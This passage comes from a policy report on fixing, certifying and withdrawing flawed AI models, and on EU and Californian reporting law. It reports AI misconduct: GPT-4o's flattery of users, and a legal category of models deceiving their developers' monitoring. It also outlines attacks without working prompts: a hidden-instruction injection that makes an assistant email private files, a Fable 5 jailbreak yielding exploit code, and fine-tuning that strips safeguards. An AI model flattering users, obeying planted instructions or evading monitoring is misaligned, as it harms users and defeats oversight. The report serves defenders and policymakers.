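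Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, return these probabilities.

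The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of a model's replies. It uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words, because a tiny change to the model can make it always choose the same one. The researchers sent each of five such prompts three times. An unchanged model that picks each word half the time has a 25% chance of giving the same word three times on one prompt, but only a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five. They found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days and could clearly match only one, the Mistral redirection, to a public notice.

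Either method can fail to distinguish a safety fix from a switch to a cheaper copy of the model or to different chips. Both would probably also miss B's repair, because a filter that checks documents need not affect the reply to "x".

Finding a substituted model is easier with a genuine copy for comparison, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may substitute another model for only some requests, or spot the auditor's questions and send those to the right model. Honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for these differences and looks for an excess of very unlikely answers. Its test stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest endpoints, and needed a few hundred requests to detect substitution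 that affected 10% of replies.

A cryptographic proof would give much stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of a specific set of weights, and then produces a proof for each request without revealing the weights (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). An evaluator could check the proofs while testing B's repaired model, and the insurer could later check that the replies it receives match the same commitment.

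The method still takes a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing proofs for the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick took about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. Checking a proof for 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most FlashProve can handle in one request, takes about 17 seconds. Anthropic also doesn't promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

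Random checks would take much less computation. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to the chip time. If a provider substituted another model for 10% of replies, proofs for 30 randomly chosen replies would expose the substitution about 96% of the time, provided the provider couldn't predict which replies the customer would choose. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that samples parts of the calculation, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but makes the proofs somewhat larger.

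A proof of the weights would not help with B's current fix, because the model behind the filter has not changed. Hardware attestation might help. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes how security features in modern chips can prove that nobody has tampered with the code running on them. That code could include the filter, but customers would have to trust the chip's maker.

### Certificates and change notices

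B should certify routine fixes itself and let the person who reported the flaw retest them. She understands the attack and can hold back some test cases from B, but she can't measure refusals across B's real traffic. For a flaw that could kill many people, an independent evaluator or a government body should repeat B's tests, as the US government did for the Claude Fable 5 fix. The certificate should name the version and give the counts, such as "no failures in 300 held-back cases on version 4.2". It should lapse when B changes the model or the filter.

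Deployers also need to know what to retest. B's change notice might read:

> On 12 March, B replaced version 4.1 of its assistant with version 4.2. B retrained the document filter and did not change the model's weights or system prompt. The new filter blocks most hidden instructions to send email. In 280 cases written by an outside evaluator, the attack succeeded 14 times on version 4.1 and three times on version 4.2. Refusals of ordinary document requests rose from 0.5% to 0.7% in 25,000 tests of each version. The model still has the flaw when it runs without the filter, including through cloud hosts. Version 4.1 remains available for comparison until 12 April, with email switched off.

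The insurer, which uses a cloud host's copy of the model, learns from the notice that it is still unprotected and should keep email switched off. If the notice promised only "safety improvements", the insurer might switch email back on. The notice leaves out the wording of the instruction, so attackers can't learn it there.

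## Withdrawing a model, and the copies that cannot be withdrawn

The developer of a hosted model can restore the previous version if an update proves worse, or stop offering the model if no version is safe enough. Neither measure affects copies that other people hold.

### Five days with a flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

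By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and people often enjoy being flattered, so a trial that measured approval was likely to produce better results for a flattering model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

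OpenAI thinks the flaw came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The company has since promised to add tests for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when user trials look good.

The rollback was quick because OpenAI controlled the service and still had an acceptable earlier version. Developers don't always have such a version. If developer B's version 4.2 started refusing too many requests, B could not simply return to version 4.1, which still emails private files to strangers.

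### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against hacking. Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

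On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The department gave 90 minutes' notice, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

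The government has published little about its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The fullest account of the government's side comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

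CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two other explanations for the order. One is based on claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is the view that the order escalated Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. It later found in tests that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could do everything shown in the Amazon report. The output Sacks calls a weapon may therefore be the same output Anthropic calls routine defensive work.

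Anthropic trained a new safety classifier with the government's help. It reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

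The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, as Tom's Hardware also reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it weakens the case for withdrawing the model. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, and Anthropic began drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks.

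### The legal basis for the order

Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreign national. Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal framework, but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The weights would be the easiest part to control, but users of a hosted model never receive them, and export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to such use, which suggests that many members thought the existing law fell short.

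Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied its order to all foreign nationals. The department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department may argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay replies that export rules already exempt a comparable case. Giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

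The order was also hard to reconcile with the president's own policy. An executive order of 2 June had called for voluntary government review of advanced models before release, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the review framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments. Developers could not prepare for a withdrawal standard they were not allowed to read. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

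### What would justify withdrawal

Anthropic does not object to withdrawal in principle. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear, fair procedures based on technical facts. That position leaves open how dangerous a flaw must be to justify withdrawing a model.

Withdrawing a model should result in less harm than keeping it online behind the best available filter. Based on the evidence in the Amazon report, suspending Fable 5 probably achieved little, because an attacker could have got the same help from Opus 4.8, which stayed online. The suspension also had drawbacks. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* describes an open letter warning that the restriction weakened American cyber defenders without meaningfully constraining their adversaries.

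The government's best reply is that the report might have pointed to a more serious problem. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards keep those abilities from the public. A technique demonstrated on minor bugs might also work on serious ones, and officials may not have known on the first evening whether it did.

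That argument supports a short suspension much better than a long one, because the case for suspension should weaken as reassuring evidence comes in. As an invented example, suppose that suspending a model costs its users $20 million a day, and that a complete bypass of its safeguards would cause $1 billion of damage a day. Suspension is then worthwhile while the chance of a complete bypass is above 2%. A regulator might reasonably put the chance at 5% on the first evening. If skilled testers then spent several days trying the technique on harder targets and failed, the estimate might fall to 0.5%, and the model should go back online.

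A narrower measure may also be enough. Anthropic could probably have sent every security-related request to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks and left the rest of the service running. For the hidden-instruction flaw, B only has to switch off email. Complete withdrawal makes more sense when nobody can separate the dangerous use from other uses, as with flattery, or when a single filter failure could kill many people.

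Before ordering a withdrawal, a government should have someone other than the finder reproduce the flaw on the version in use. In an emergency, it could order the withdrawal first and have the flaw reproduced within a day or two. It should also give the developer written reasons and state what would end the suspension. Otherwise the developer has to guess what to fix, and customers can't tell whether to wait or switch to another model. Officials should treat a restriction that the developer can't apply, such as one based on nationality, as a full withdrawal when they weigh the harm it would cause.

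### Copies that stay in use

| Copy | Who can switch it off | What the original developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Current hosted version | The developer | Filter it, roll it back or suspend it |
| Old hosted version that some products still use | The developer | Add a filter, or retire the version and risk breaking those products |
| Copy at a cloud host | The host | Send the host a fix and press it to install it |
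| Downloaded weights | Whoever holds them | Publish a better version and a warning |
| Model that someone fine-tuned from the weights | Its maker, and anyone who downloaded it | Warn the makers it can find |

Deployers often keep their product on one version of a model to avoid regressions, so the insurer might stay on version 4.1 long after B has released 4.2. For a hosted model, B can protect such customers by putting the same filter in front of both versions. If only a change to the weights will help, B has to retire the old version and give deployers time to test the new one, subject to any support period that the law requires. B should still keep a private copy of the old version for emergency rollbacks and so that researchers can reproduce old reports.

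Open-weight models are harder to withdraw. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. If people had found the same flattery in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have removed its official copy, but everyone who had already downloaded the model could have kept using and sharing it.

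Governments have the same difficulty. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the US federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating open-weight models.

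### Whether flaws and safeguards survive alteration

Many people who download a model fine-tune it. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that the fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak weaknesses from the released model. Later fixes to the released model don't reach these copies automatically, so a company that fine-tuned version 4.1 must either repeat its work on version 4.2 or repair its own copy to get the fix.

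Fine-tuning often weakens a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. *SafeGene* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families for ordinary tasks and tested them with harmful prompts. Attacks succeeded 32% of the time on average before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards. Deployers may not notice, because the models do their new tasks well. *DataRx* (2026) found that models generally did better on the task when the training settings changed the weights more at each step. It disputes an earlier conclusion that well-meaning users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

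*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several fine-tuning methods and found that safety could improve, worsen or stay the same. The starting model mattered a good deal. Google's Gemma became less safe in all 11 categories of harm, while Meta's Llama held up best. A deployer therefore has to test its fine-tuned model to know whether the original developer's safety results still apply.

Deliberately removing safeguards is much more reliable. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards trained out. When independent testers attacked defences against such training, even the best held for only a few hundred training steps. An attacker may still need only minutes and tens of dollars to break defences that last for thousands of steps.

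Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to give longer-lasting protection, at least for whole scientific fields. But Casper and colleagues describe a model with little knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. An attacker with the right documents may therefore need the model to know much less.

### What developers, hosts and deployers can still do

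A developer's best opportunity to catch a flaw comes before it publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends releasing riskier models in stages. Its example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write the framework. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through a programming interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The flattery in GPT-4o became obvious within three days of public use, so a few weeks of hosted access would give a developer a good chance of finding a flaw like that while it could still withdraw the model.

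Tse and colleagues also want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make from it. A developer would have to fine-tune its own model for harmful purposes and test what it could then do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

After release, the developer can publish a corrected version and, for people who have already fine-tuned the old one, a separate repair. *SafeGene* provides such a repair as an adapter, a small set of additional weights. It cut the average success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned models from 40% to 28%, a useful but partial improvement for a deployer, and left their accuracy on the intended tasks almost unchanged. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that needs no further training, for organisations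 that have to decide whether to use, block or repair a model when they know only part of how its supplier made it. Both repairs work only if the person holding the model installs them, and people who want a model without safeguards will not.

Finding everyone who needs a repair is a large job. *Safety Direction Adapter* counted about 2,700 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that were labelled as derived from just four small base models. Private and unlabelled copies would add to that number. Casper and colleagues describe methods that work out a model's family tree from its weights. A hosting site could use these to find relatives of a flawed model and put warnings on their pages. Hosting sites can also remove models that break their rules, although they struggle to identify them all. Removal makes a model harder to find, even if copies survive elsewhere.

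Companies that host open-weight models for other people have more control, because they can filter requests or install a new version for all their customers at once. OpenRouter passes requests to such companies, and Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. A developer with a serious flaw to fix should contact the largest hosts first, since a handful of them may account for much of the model's use.

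A deployer that runs its own copy of a model has to maintain that copy itself. It should record which version the copy came from, so that it can tell which warnings apply, and repeat its safety tests whenever it fine-tunes the model.

### Disclosure when nobody can deliver a fix

Once a model's weights have been downloaded, an embargo mostly gives the finder time to warn people. Under its disclosure policy, Transluce may notify both the developer of an affected system and the platforms that host it. The policy's 60-day limit does not apply when no fix is feasible.

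The right approach depends on who would be harmed. If an open-weight assistant obeys hidden instructions, its users are the victims, and a warning lets them protect themselves. The finder could give the developer and the main hosts a week or two to prepare advice, then publish the affected versions, the models known to derive from them, and the features to switch off. The finder should keep the wording of the instructions private, but deployers need a way to check their own models. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could run the test for them, or share the test with deployers it has vetted.

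Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded model to get weapons instructions will not want to install a fix. Keeping the jailbreak secret also does less good than it would for a hosted model, because that person can often download a version that already lacks safeguards. But the method may still work on other companies' hosted models, so the finder should not publish it and should tell those companies privately.

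The finder should also warn people who can make the harmful answers less useful. If an open-weight model can find a serious security hole in a widely used program, the program's maker needs to know, because it can still issue a patch. If the model gives real help with a pathogen, the finder should warn health authorities and the companies that make DNA to order, which can check what their customers are buying. Tse and colleagues similarly conclude that when a model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to involve others besides the developer, because nobody can recall the weights.

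## What the law already requires: reporting and fixing

Most of the reports and warnings described so far are voluntary, but companies that sell AI products in Europe or train very large models have some legal duties. Most of these duties begin only after someone has exploited a flaw or suffered harm, and few require a fix.

The main laws are the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the EU's AI Act, and California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July.

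| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and devices sold in the EU | Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | A national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | From 11 December 2027 |
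| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office | A general duty to reduce systemic risks |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days | A national authority or the AI Office | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Only what a large developer's own published framework promises |

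### Twenty-four hours after confirming an attack

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* describes a single online form that sends each report to the right national team and to ENISA.

Suppose developer B sells its assistant as an app, and on Monday morning its staff notice odd outgoing emails. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday they establish that a criminal is using the hidden instruction to steal customers' files. B must send an early warning by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and a fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Friday. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. Switching off the assistant's email would probably count as a mitigation, so the final report would be due long before B could retrain the model.

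The 24 hours run from Tuesday because of how the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 interprets awareness. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment, which it must make without delay, establishes exploitation with "a reasonable degree of certainty". The reporting platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026), so B should keep its own record. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects regulators to look to it.

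B must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves. If B is slow, the national team can tell them instead. That team normally forwards the report to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold. It can delay this for security reasons, including during coordinated disclosure, so reporting to the government doesn't necessarily end an embargo.

Severe incidents must be reported on the same 24-hour and 72-hour timetable, with a final report due within a month of the second notification. An incident is severe if it could compromise the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or put malicious code on a user's systems, even if it has not yet done any damage.

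The threshold for reporting a vulnerability is higher. According to SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity agency has clarified that a published attack does not count as active exploitation until someone observes its use. A company selling a product that contained the faulty React code would have had to report the vulnerability after a confirmed break-in through its own product, but not when someone published a working attack.

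The reporting duty covers products already on the market and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers need not report exploitation they knew about before 11 September.

### When a hosted model falls outside the Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, which the Commission distinguishes from services that people only access over the internet. An app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports another product's functions. B's website and programming interface give access to software running on B's servers, so they would normally fall outside the Act.

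B's phone app probably brings the hosted model back in. Under the guidance, remote processing counts as part of a product if it meets three conditions:

- The processing happens at a distance from the user.
- The product could not perform one of its functions without it.
- The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or had someone do so under its responsibility.

The app cannot answer questions without the model, and B built both, so all three conditions seem to be met. The Act could then cover the weights when a customer uses the app but not when the same customer uses B's website.

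Suppose the insurer offers its own claims app, which sends requests to B's model at the cloud host. The insurer did not develop the model, so the model is probably not part of its product, but the insurer must still assess the risk of relying on it. If criminals exploited the app through the hidden instruction, the duty to report the attack might fall on the insurer and not on B, which supplied only a hosted service.

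If the insurer built an open-weight model into the app itself, the model would be a component. The insurer would have to report a vulnerability in that component only if attackers had exploited it in the insurer's own product. From December 2027, the insurer would also have to report any vulnerability it finds in the component to whoever maintains it, unless it can confirm that they already know.

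The developer of that open-weight model may have no duties under the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free open-source software generally does not count as placed on the market, though it can if a company uses it to make money from other products or services. The definition of open-source software depends on publicly available source code, so it does not fit a file of weights well.

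Other laws cover some incidents on hosted services. The EU's NIS 2 directive applies to many cloud services and requires them to report significant incidents. Data protection law generally requires companies to report a personal data breach to a regulator within 72 hours. If a browser-only chatbot showed one customer another's account, its operator would probably have to report that, even though the Cyber Resilience Act would not apply.

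### Repairs from December 2027

The Act currently requires B to report an attack on its app but not to fix the flaw. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities effectively throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The Act sets no fixed deadline for repairs.

Manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools. SpaceXAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report of a chemical-weapons jailbreak would not be enough on its own to meet that rule, if the report concerned a covered product.

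Manufacturers can limit the work that five years of support requires. When a later version is a substantial modification, the manufacturer may fix only that version, provided users can move to it free of charge and without paying to change their hardware or software environment. According to SCHUTZWERK, ordinary testing and configuration do not count as such a cost. B could therefore stop repairing version 4.1 while the insurer was still checking version 4.2 for regressions.

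Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the repair duties until someone substantially modifies them after that date. A security update that only reduces risk normally doesn't end the exemption, but an update that adds external connections or changes how data moves may. An assistant that gains new tools every few months would probably lose its exemption quickly, while an abandoned one might keep it forever, though its manufacturer would still have to report attacks.

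### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test the models, including by attacking them, and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. They apply to both hosted and open-weight models.

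A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for language models because they usually cause harm through what a person does with their answers.

The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, turns this into deadlines:

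- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signatories also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. Developers that haven't signed it have only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

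### High-risk systems after the postponement

High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants or sets the price of health insurance. If their developers have reason to think a system breaks the Act, they will have to immediately repair it, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. This duty is much firmer than anything in Article 55, but the Omnibus postponed it from August 2026. It now begins on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

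It is less clear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 applies yet. A consultation notice, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), gave August 2026 as the duty's start date. The Omnibus postpones the neighbouring rules on high-risk systems without naming Article 73, so read literally, the duty is already in force. But the Omnibus also postpones the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 73 probably covers nothing until December 2027.

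Once the duty takes effect, developers will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports go to the authority in the country where the incident happened. If one company developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, reports usually go to the AI Office instead, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

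Systems already in use on the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A biased hiring tool that an employer installs in November 2027 and never alters could stay exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The Omnibus also requires some developers to pass information about flaws down the supply chain. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The original developer is exempt if it clearly specifies that nobody may convert the system to a high-risk use. A sentence in its terms of use might be enough, which would make this useful duty easy to avoid.

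### A new duty to correct reported misuse

One part of the AI Act comes close to requiring developers to fix reported jailbreaks, but only those that produce sexual images and similar material. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems designed to produce intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The ban also covers a general-purpose system that lacks adequate safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. Adequate safeguards must reliably prevent the output and "correct observed or reported misuse".

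Suppose a researcher finds that simply rewording a prompt gets an image generator to undress a real person in a photograph. The developer does not have to report this to anyone. But if it ignores the researcher and the rewording keeps working, its product may become illegal to sell in the EU, even if no victim has come forward. One successful prompt would not necessarily put the developer in breach, because the Act requires reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones.

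Legislators did not write the same test for instructions on making weapons, though they could have. If its model is large enough, a developer that ignores a report of a nerve-agent jailbreak is accountable under the more general wording of Article 55.

### California and New York

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury.
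- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, resulting in death or injury.
- A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A cyberattack in which a criminal gang directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, regardless of the damage.

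The law also excludes risks from information that the public can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This would cover information in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. The wording avoids a problem in Anthropic's severity scale, under which five companies with the same weakness could each cite the other four to justify a lower rating.

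California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but it does not directly require any developer to repair flaws. If B's framework promised to block any universal jailbreak for biological weapons within a week, B would have a legal duty to do so. A vaguer framework would give the state much less to enforce. Developers also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could stop B from praising its safeguards after learning that they had failed.

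Outsiders will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from January 2027. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. It also says that companies need not report a specific and substantial danger to the public before it causes harm, and that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation.

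New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. At the federal level, the executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse. Executive orders direct government agencies, so this one does not by itself require private developers to report anything.

### A universal jailbreak that nobody has used

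Suppose a researcher privately sends B a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give detailed help with hacking and growing pathogens. B confirms that it works and finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has used it.

B has no duty to report the jailbreak as an incident under any of these laws. Nobody has exploited it, so the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting period has not started. There is no serious incident to report to the AI Office and no critical safety incident to report to California. This would still be true if someone posted the jailbreak online, until a malicious user tried it.

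The AI Act still requires B to reduce systemic risks, and a jailbreak for biological weapons is clearly one. If B has signed the Code, it has also agreed to update the risk report it gives the AI Office when it has reason to think its assessment is materially inaccurate. A working universal jailbreak could easily be such a reason, so the AI Office might learn of it from the updated report, though later and in less detail than from an incident report.

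From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act may also require B to fix the jailbreak. This depends on whether the Act's repair rules cover B's app and whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability in it. The Act was written to address threats to products and their users, but this jailbreak mainly threatens other people.

If B ignores the researcher, she can report the vulnerability to a national cybersecurity team or ENISA, which take voluntary reports from anyone about covered products and must keep the information confidential. The national team may handle mandatory reports first, and the Act does not require it to make B fix anything. California also takes reports from the public, but only of critical safety incidents, and the state may choose not to review them.

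### The same jailbreak after an attack

Now suppose a criminal gang uses the jailbreak to write code that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. B finds the gang's conversations in its logs.

B's clearest duty is under the AI Act, which requires it to report the death to the AI Office. A death is a serious incident even if the model contributed to it only indirectly. Under the Code, B has ten days to report after learning of the model's involvement, or two if the shutdown is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 would not apply even after 2027 unless the gang had used a high-risk system, and a general-purpose assistant normally isn't one.

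In California, B probably has nothing to report, because people directed the attack and the harm is far below the threshold. If the jailbreak had instead given expert-level help with a biological weapon that killed more than 50 people, B would have to report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if more people were in imminent danger.

The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to apply. The gang exploited a weakness in B's safeguards without B's permission, which resembles active exploitation. But B's product leaked nothing and kept working, and the hospital may never have used it. The Commission has said it may publish guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act. Until it does, B would be sensible to send the early warning, since under the Cyber Resilience Act reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability.

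The theft of files through the hidden instruction is a much easier case, because the victims are B's own users and the harm is a loss of confidentiality. B would probably also have to report a personal data breach.

None of these laws sets a date by which B must block the jailbreak, even after the death at the hospital. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand that B take measures, up to withdrawing the model, but B has no deadline until someone imposes one.

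### A harmful tendency with no attacker

A developer can know for months that its chatbot encourages delusions without having to report it. No attacker is involved, so the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply. People confiding in the chatbot does not by itself make it a high-risk system, and California's list of reportable incidents does not include flattery.

Article 55 begins to apply once the flaw contributes to someone's death or serious harm to their health, but it is hard to connect a particular person's harm to the model. In the earlier example, B could estimate from a sample of conversations that the chatbot seriously harms about ten people a week, yet be unable to name any of them. This estimate is good evidence of harm, but a duty that depends on an incident may not begin until a family or a journalist brings B a case.

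Some other behavioural flaws are easier to report. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, discrimination by a hiring tool may count as a serious incident even without physical injury, if it breaches laws on fundamental rights. In California, a model that deceived B's monitoring systems during ordinary use could be reportable before it hurt anyone.

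## Liability for flaws, updates and missing updates

People hurt by a flaw usually have to sue for compensation, because the reporting laws don't provide it. What they must prove depends on where they live. In the European Union, they can sue under product liability rules that don't require proof of carelessness. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and judges are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product.

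### What the new EU rules cover

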